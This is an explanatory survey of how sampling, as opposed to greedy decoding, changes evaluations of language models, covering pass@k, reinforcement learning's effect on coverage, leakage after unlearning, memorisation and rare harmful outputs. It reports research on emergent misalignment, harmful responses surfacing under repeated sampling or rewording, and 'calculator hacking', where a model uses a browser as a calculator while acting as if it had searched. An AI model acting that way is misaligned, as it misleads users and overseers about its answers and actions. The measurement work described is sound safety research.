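A correct answer can also follow from faulty reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought from Llama 3 8B that had reached the reference answer on GSM8K and judged 96 of them sound. Of the 15 chains from questions the model got right in at most 10% of samples, 11 were sound, so most of these rare successes were not lucky guesses. Three of the other four came from a question whose reference answer was wrong. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified a group of questions on which correct answers tended to come with much poorer reasoning, and further training did not improve that reasoning.

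Without a way to check answers, a user cannot tell which response is correct. On MATH problems, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then picked one answer per problem by majority vote or with a model trained to score responses. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot find a correct answer that the model gives 2% of the time if it gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and drawing more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

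If sampling is unlimited, solving a problem at least once is not evidence of capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. The softmax gives every token some probability, so without truncation the boundary includes every problem with a correct response that fits within the length limit. With truncation, the boundary depends on the cutoff. The paper's experiments count the problems solved within 64 attempts, which is more useful but depends on the choice of 64.

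### Standards for a capability

A standard for capability has to specify how often the model must succeed and with what help. The table applies four possible standards to a question with p = 0.02.

| Standard | Does a model with p = 0.02 meet it? |
|---|---|
| One success in unlimited attempts | Yes, as would any model with p above 0 |
| Reliable success | No, when sampling at T = 1 |
| Success with a usable checker | Usually, if 100 attempts are affordable |
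| Success after modest training | Probably, if the correct responses use a sound method |

Reliable success matters most to someone who will see only one response. Oh and colleagues measure it with pass^k, the chance that all k samples are correct. For one question, this is p^k, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. A model needs a p of about 0.92 to have an even chance of getting eight out of eight right. At p = 0.02, both samples in a pair are correct about once in 2,500 pairs.

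This verdict can change with the decoding rule. If the program in the earlier example were 390 tokens long and the right token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, sampling at T = 1 would succeed only 2% of the time, but greedy decoding would succeed every time. A p of 0.02 could therefore come from either a model that would be reliable at temperature zero or one whose greedy answer is always wrong.

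With a checker, the user can keep sampling until a response passes. At p = 0.02, this takes 50 attempts on average. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong responses, only 67% of the accepted responses are correct, and if it accepts 5%, only 29% are. A checker for a rarely solved problem therefore has to reject nearly all wrong responses. In programming, tests can serve as the checker, but Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. Their results were similar when they excluded those problems.

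Several attempts with one model can also cost less than a single attempt with another. In 2024, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. In such cases, the model and the checker together have a capability that the model may lack alone.

Success after modest training is a more demanding test of what a model has already learned. In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts the same problem several times, and some attempts must succeed for it to learn from them. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how rare a useful action can be before reinforcement learning stops working. They trained small models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key keeps failing, the lock has probably changed and the player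 should try a hammer, but the models rarely did.

A model's chance of learning to switch depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one success with the hammer. When that number was about 10, the model learned to switch in 10% of training runs. At about 35 it did so in half of them, and at about 80 in 90%. With p = 0.02 and groups of eight attempts, 15% of groups would contain a success. If the same threshold held, the model would have an even chance of learning to switch after about 235 groups, or 1,900 attempts.

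This is only a rough guide to larger models. The models in the experiment had at most 85 million parameters, and changing the training method moved the threshold. The successes also have to share a method that works on other problems. If the evaluator trains the model on the same question as in the test, it may learn only the answer. When the correct responses rest on poor reasoning, as in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon*, p above zero does not show that training will help.

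### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

If a model solves a problem only after training, the training may have created the ability or made an existing solution more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to tell these apart, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

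Training can have this effect by making some solutions nearly certain and others very rare. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and a base model has a 10% chance of solving the first in one attempt and a 2% chance of solving the second. After training, the chances are 90% and 0%. The average score with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, while coverage with 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

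Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. On two problems they checked, the base model gave the trained model's responses fairly high probabilities. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes solutions easier to sample without adding new ways of reasoning. By contrast, training on a stronger model's responses raised coverage at every k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning mostly preserved the range of problems a model could solve. Power sampling also supports this view, since it brought some base models' scores close to those of trained models without any training.

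### Objections to the pass@k comparison

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. It proposes counting a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On that measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts.

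Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the responses to the hardest questions that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain most of the base models' coverage on GSM8K, but they checked too few AIME questions to rule it out there. Guessing cannot explain the similar results in programming, where a solution had to pass tests.

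Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in total coverage can hide new abilities. They followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. During training, the model became able to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

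When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to cause the decline that Yue and colleagues found. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also raised coverage by changing the training objective. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, its trained model solved all 23 that the base model had solved, and some others.

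A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a nonzero probability p of solving it on each attempt. If p is 0.002, there is a 60% chance that all 256 attempts fail. If p then rose to 0.02, the problem would look newly solvable, although the model could already produce a solution.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent results are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on mathematics and found that coverage at 1,024 attempts usually fell on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage rose from 34.0% to 51.0%.

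They also compared the methods that the two models used on 240 questions, sampling 16 responses from each model for each question. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses. This is weak evidence that training created those methods, because a method that the base model uses in 5% of its responses would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

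Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models with their fully trained versions on three tests that require a series of actions. Such tasks seemed a likely place to find new abilities because they are less common in the text used to train base models. Repeated attempts helped the base model more in 36 of the 42 comparisons. On WebShop, training raised the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B completed every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never completed in 128 attempts from 12.4% to 44%.

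These comparisons cover all training after the base model, so they do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues also switched off the trained models' extended reasoning in the main tests and gave the base models a different prompt and tool format. Still, the results show that base models already have many abilities often attributed to later training, given enough attempts and a suitable set-up.

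Zhai and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by using it to train one model to search for information. On questions that required one search to build on another, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 before training. It solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could solve.

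*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search model. The model's best of two attempts after training scored higher on average than its best of 16 before training. Of the training questions it had failed in all 16 attempts, 37.2% became partly solvable. But a question with a 2% chance of being solved on each attempt has a 72% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve many of these questions occasionally. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly trained base models and raised both their single-attempt accuracy and their coverage on GSM8K, but it has a similar limitation because it measured coverage with only 32 attempts.

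Training can raise coverage just by making an existing solution more probable, so higher coverage does not prove that training created an ability. For example, raising p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raises pass@1024 from 10% to almost 100%. Training can also create an ability while lowering overall coverage, if losses on some questions outweigh gains on others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore argues that the general question of whether training creates abilities is badly posed, and asks instead what training can achieve from a given starting point. That depends on whether the model already knows the component skills and how often it combines them into a full solution. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes making rare solutions more common from finding solutions that were previously out of reach, which may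 require search, interaction or new information.

The puzzle experiment shows why the starting point matters. When the hammer was chosen in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made the hammer even rarer. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch, so what had looked like a fixed limit was due to too little training.

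When a run succeeded, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine types of obstacle at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training reinforced a general skill of switching after repeated failure, which the model then applied to an obstacle where it had never practised switching. The model already had this skill in some situations, but it had not previously succeeded on that type of obstacle.

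## Rare outputs that a greedy run does not show

A greedy response that doesn't show an unwanted behaviour puts only a weak limit on how often the behaviour appears when the model is sampled. Every other possible response might show it, so the behaviour's probability can be as high as 1 minus the probability of the greedy response. In the earlier example of a 50-token response with a probability of 0.99 per token, up to about 40% of samples could show the behaviour. At 500 tokens, the limit rises to 99.3%.

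### Upper bounds from samples

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent samples and s of them show the behaviour. The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, gives an upper bound on its true rate. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p at which s or fewer occurrences would happen only 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ˢ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

If the behaviour never occurs, s is 0 and the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

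| Occurrences | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% | 0.105% |

A behaviour that never appears in 100 samples could still occur at a rate of almost 3%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test with 100 samples will miss the behaviour 99% of the time, but a product used a million times will produce it about 100 times. An evaluator needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

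If a single random sample doesn't show the rare output, the 95% confidence upper bound on that output's rate is still 95%. A greedy response doesn't support even this weak bound because it is not a random draw, and repeating it adds no information about the other responses.

The formula does apply to greedy responses when the prompts are drawn at random. If none of 3,000 greedy responses shows the behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of prompts from the same source produce it under greedy decoding. When sampled, the model might still show the behaviour occasionally on every one of those prompts.

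### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The gap can be very large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse. They compared one greedy response to each request with 10,000 samples at T = 1. Another model judged which responses were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 samples |
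|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request even if only one response in 10,000 was harmful, so it does not show that these models often comply. Its figures are also reliable only if the judge is very accurate. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if the model always refused. The figure for Olmo suggests the judge wrongly flagged responses less often than that, at least for Olmo.

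The rate can also vary widely between wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to bypass the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Qwen2.5 7B would respond harmfully 0.02% of the time to the original and 45% of the time to the worst rewording.

### Tests of unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or the contents of a book, from a model. Evaluators usually test it by asking the model about that material and decoding greedily.

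In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

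A bound can exceed 10% even when the measured rate is zero, since 28 samples without the keyword would give a bound of 10.1%. But with 1,024 samples, the number the researchers used in other experiments, the bound would exceed 10% only if the keyword appeared in at least about 8% of the samples.

Greedy decoding represented the sampled responses better on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. For two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the greedy score matched the average score of the samples. The score measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the response. The samples still varied considerably, which an average can hide. An average of 0.3 could mean that every response repeats 30% of the answer, or that 30% of responses repeat all of it, which is much worse if the answer is a password.

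### Leak@k and the effect of one token

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when a user asks the same question repeatedly. Each response gets a score S from 0 to 1 for how much of the removed information it reveals. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)].

If each response either leaks or does not, leak@k is the same as pass@k with leaks in place of correct answers. Its estimator adapts the pass@k estimator by averaging the highest score over every set of k responses. For example, if three responses score 0, 0.2 and 1, the three pairs have highest scores of 0.2, 1 and 1, so leak@2 is about 0.73. The researchers drew 200 responses per question to estimate leak@k for k up to 128.

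They found that sampling a single token can make the rest of an answer likely. Unlearning may make the first token of the answer less likely than some other token, so that greedy decoding never picks it, but leave the later tokens very probable once the first has been sampled. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.02 and each of the next nine has 0.98. The complete answer then has a probability of 1.7%, and 128 samples have an 88% chance of including it.

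The table shows the results on TOFU at T = 1 without truncation. A response scored 1 if it implied the correct answer and 0 if it did not. The retrained model is one trained without the material to be forgotten, so it shows what complete forgetting would look like.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the material | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
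| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

NPO is an established unlearning method. Scholten and colleagues had proposed the entropy penalty, which makes a model more certain of its responses to questions about the forgotten material, so that samples vary less. The penalty did not reduce leakage in this test. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaking responses to the material to be forgotten.

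Leakage also rose with k on MUSE-News, which tests the removal of news articles. Under NPO, the average highest score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128 samples. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, leakage rose for a method called RMU but stayed at 26% for NPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing. NPO had damaged the model's ability to answer at all. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form responses were gibberish.

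On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With p = 0.2, leakage hardly rose with k even at T = 1. This is expected, because p = 0.2 keeps only the top-ranked token whenever that token's probability is at least 0.2, so sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding was more reliable for comparing methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the methods' rankings mostly stayed the same across sampling settings and values of k, and mostly matched those from greedy decoding. An evaluator could therefore often use greedy decoding to choose the better of two methods, but not to conclude that either had removed the knowledge. Rankings do sometimes change with the number of samples. In the table, LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with one sample but more with 128.

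### When a leak is only a guess

One question in MUSE-News is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. None of the three unlearned models tested gave this answer under greedy decoding, but each gave it at least once in 64 samples at a temperature of 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues present this as evidence that unlearning had not removed the information.

But the retrained model also answered 669 in one of its 64 samples. It had not trained on the article, so it was guessing unless another document contained the number. 669 is an easy guess because it is close to 666, and a model that guesses it 2% of the time has a 73% chance of doing so at least once in 64 samples.

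The same problem affects the TOFU results. TOFU's authors are invented, so the retrained model had no other source for the facts about them, yet it scored 62.2% with 128 samples. That score, rather than zero, is the meaningful baseline. NPO scored 12 percentage points above it, which is evidence of remaining knowledge. BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below the baseline, so it is not evidence of a leak. RULE's 4.1% is so far below the baseline that RULE may have taught the model to avoid the correct answers, which is different from the model never having learned them.

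A guess is also less useful to someone trying to recover the information, because they can't tell which of several route numbers is correct. But if 669 appears far more often than it would in the retrained model's outputs, the samples do reveal something.

### Extracting memorised text

Guessing is much less likely to explain an exact match with a long passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces the greedy test of memorisation described earlier with one based on repeated sampling.

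A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n samples have at least probability p of including its exact continuation. If one sample produces the continuation with probability q, this requires

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

The evaluator can calculate q directly from the token probabilities. In one example from Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 36 tokens of the continuation all ranked first and the 37th ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different 37th token, although every later token in the passage ranked first given the passage up to that point. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the whole continuation with probability 16.2%, so 14 samples would have a 90% chance of including it.

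Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the emails with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With top-k sampling, the highest extraction rates they found were 9.04% for the 2.8B model and 16.07% for the 12B model. The gap between the two methods was larger for the 12B model (13 percentage points, compared with 7.7), although the ratio of the top-k rate to the greedy rate was smaller (5.2, compared with 7.0).

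With only a few samples, greedy decoding can instead overstate the risk of extraction, because each sampled token has a small chance of departing from the passage, and these chances add up. For Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 samples per email for the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction to reach the greedy rate. When the required chance was 99.9%, it took more than 169. A service that limits how often users can repeat a prompt may therefore expose less text than its greedy score suggests.

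The greedy test also ranked two models in the wrong order for judging rare outputs. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had a higher (n, p) rate at every n when compared at the same p.

To check for chance matches, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. With a required probability of 90%, 500,000 samples would extract 0.3% of these, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so they may have been easier or harder to predict than Enron's. Still, this comparison, which the bus-route example lacks, shows that few of the matches were due to chance.

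### Whole books

A model can have memorised much of a single work even if its average extraction rate across works is low. In the study of copyrighted books described earlier, Cooper and colleagues applied probabilistic extraction to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would reproduce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token.

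Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of each of two books consists of passages that the model reproduces with at least the stated probability.

| Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
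| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

The 0.1% threshold is far above the probability of a chance match. When Cooper and colleagues tested a book published after the model's training ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations had a probability above 1 in 10¹⁵.

Sampling from one prompt can also miss memorised text. The researchers extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

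Beam search can also find memorised text without random sampling, since it is as deterministic as greedy decoding. Using a beam width of eight, the researchers started Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. They had to insert chapter headings where the output would otherwise have ended, but apart from that they prompted the model only with text it had already generated. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once, so it can recover a memorised passage even when the passage's next token ranks second at some point.

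### Misalignment measured as a rate

Researchers usually sample when they study emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow data, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), for example, samples 100 responses to each of eight open-ended questions at temperature 1. A judge model scores each response for alignment and coherence. Responses that aren't coherent enough are excluded, and the result is the share of the rest that are misaligned.

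Rates of misaligned responses are often low. *Position* (2026) trained a model on aesthetic preferences and sampled 150 responses to each of eight questions. Of the 918 coherent responses, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. If every question had that rate, one sample per question would produce no misaligned responses 62% of the time. Even if every response were coherent, one greedy response per question could only give a rate that is a multiple of 12.5%, such as 0% or 12.5%.

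Other models misbehave much more often. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 168 prompts and found rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% in models trained on medical, financial and sports data. It also compared the log-probabilities of fixed pairs of misaligned and aligned responses before and after training. In nine of ten validation pairs, training made the misaligned response more probable relative to the aligned one. This comparison detects a shift without sampling, but it does not show how often the model would write a misaligned response.

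The rates also depend on the scoring cutoffs. *Inoculation Prompting* counts a response as misaligned if its alignment score is below 50 out of 100, while *Position* requires a score below 30. The two papers also use different cutoffs for discarding incoherent responses, so their rates are not directly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a rate at one pair of cutoffs can reflect both real differences between models and the choice of cutoffs. It also reports each base model's misalignment rate, since a model may have given some of the same answers before the training under study.

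Whether researchers use an average score or a rate may matter less when they are testing only whether training caused misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that the two measures agreed in 22 of 23 tests. An average is less suitable for finding rare, severe responses, because one very bad response in 1,000 barely changes it.

Sampling hundreds of responses to only a few questions can also make a bound look stronger than it is. If none of 1,200 responses to eight questions is misaligned, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.25% for those eight questions. But even if the eight questions were drawn at random, this result does not rule out misaligned answers to up to 31% of other questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore averages the responses to each question before its main statistical tests, and treats both questions and responses as sources of uncertainty.

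### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

When a behaviour is too rare to appear in a test, an evaluator can try to extrapolate from the probabilities measured in that test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

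The method transforms each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them. It then extends the line to make the forecast. A straight line implies that −log p for the riskiest prompt falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line gives a highest probability of 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts, or about 1 in 32,000.

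Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

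These errors are large, but a clean greedy run would give no forecast at all. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, so they missed other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled responses and looked for keywords, the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test, because only the ten highest scores determine the line. The researchers drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the results do not show how well the method works when users behave differently.

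A harmful response can be likely across many prompts even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

Angell and colleagues estimate each prompt's probability more directly with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change. With k samples, the estimate is

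(1/k) × Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the response's probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 originally and 1 in 10 after the change. About 50 of 500 samples will contain it, each with a weight of 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would miss it in 500 attempts 95% of the time.

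In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can badly underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful response that the original gives.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep greedy decoding and look for rare prompts instead. They first find prompts that lead to somewhat long or repetitive responses, then search near those for worse ones, tracking how rare each stage is. If one prompt in ten passes at each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000. This probability is the share of prompts with a bad greedy response, not the chance of a bad response to a given prompt. The prompts come from an artificial distribution of token sequences, so the researchers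 warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI has checked its forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same behaviours in real conversations. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

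The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which drawing more samples would not fix.

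Even a perfect simulation of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely and then correcting the estimate, as importance sampling does with responses. But if a new model has a tool that earlier ones lacked, past conversations may contain no situation where it could misuse that tool.

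## Choosing a decoding rule for the question being asked

A greedy response shows which token a model ranks as most likely at each step. An evaluator has to sample to learn how often users will get a good answer, how much several attempts would help, or how often the model does something harmful.

The table applies each measurement to one case, using invented numbers. A company is testing an assistant that turns staff requests into database commands, and the product samples at T = 1. The test request is to delete duplicate customer records and keep the newest copy of each. The greedy response is a correct command.

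| Question | Measurement | Invented result | Is the greedy response enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model rank first? | Greedy decoding with log-probabilities | A correct command. At the decisive step, the right sort order has a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.44 | Yes, but only the log-probabilities show the near-tie |
| How will users usually find it? | Average over samples at the product's settings | 108 of 200 samples are correct (54%) | No, it makes the assistant look reliable |
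| What can it reach with several tries and a checker? | Pass@k | Pass@5 is 98% | Yes, if the question is only whether the model can write the command |
| How often does it do something rare? | A rate with a confidence bound | 2 of 5,000 samples delete every customer record (0.04%, upper bound 0.13%) | No, it shows no sign of the problem |

If the company saw only the greedy command, it might release a product that gets this request wrong almost half the time. About four in every 10,000 commands would delete every customer record. The greedy command is enough, though, to show that the model can write a correct one. The company could also test sampled commands on a copy of the database until one works, which would take 1.9 attempts on average.

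The second answer changes if the product runs at temperature zero, because users would then get the greedy command, apart from any rounding differences. A small change in the wording of the request could still reverse the near-tie, so the company would need greedy responses to many versions of the request.

### Why DeepSeek stopped using greedy scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives two reasons for not using greedy decoding to score such models. Greedy responses repeated themselves more, and scores varied a lot between checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). Developers checking whether training is working need a score that doesn't jump between similar versions. The jumps probably happen because a small change to the model can reverse a near-tie between two tokens early in a long chain of thought, much as rounding can.

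DeepSeek instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95. It drew 64 responses per question for AIME and GPQA, 16 for MATH and the programming contests on Codeforces, and 8 for LiveCodeBench, another programming test. It reports the average accuracy of these responses as pass@1. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on another reasoning model, used the same temperature and top-p, with 64 responses per question for AIME, 16 for LiveCodeBench, and only one for Arena-Hard, where a second model grades the responses.

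*Light-R1* (2025) tested whether so many samples were necessary. Scores for the same model differed between runs by more than 3 percentage points with 16 or fewer samples per question, and by about 1 point with 64. Other measurements can need fewer. When Arthur compared the length of models' reasoning with human reaction times, the correlations settled after 8 to 19 runs, depending on the model. Averaging 25 runs at T = 1 raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 under greedy decoding to 0.55, though some of that rise would come from averaging out noise.

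The choice of metric matters as much as the number of samples. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes avg@16, the average accuracy of 16 responses, from pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct response among 16. A model that gets exactly one of 16 responses right on every problem has an avg@16 of about 6% and a pass@16 of 100%.

Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the Qwen models, reports both kinds of score for one test in its August 2026 model card (a document that a developer publishes with a model) for Qwen3.8-27B. On ClawEval-MM, which tests the use of tools with images, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus each passed 57.4% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but their average scores were 56.9 and 60.1, respectively. The average for Qwen3.7-Plus is higher than its pass@3 rate, which is possible only if the average gives partial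 credit.

### Developers' recommended settings

| Model | Mode | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3 | Non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |

Qwen's *Quickstart* tells users of Qwen3 not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, where the model writes a chain of thought before its answer, because it can make responses worse and cause endless repetition. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* repeats the warning. To reduce repetition, Qwen also suggests a presence penalty of up to 2, which works much like the repetition penalty described earlier, but warns that a high value can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

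The recommended temperature for thinking mode rose from 0.6 for Qwen3 to 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. If an evaluator tests each model at its recommended settings, the comparison shows what users who follow the advice would get, but not how much of any improvement comes from the new temperature. To separate the effect of the temperature from that of the model, the evaluator has to run both models at both temperatures.

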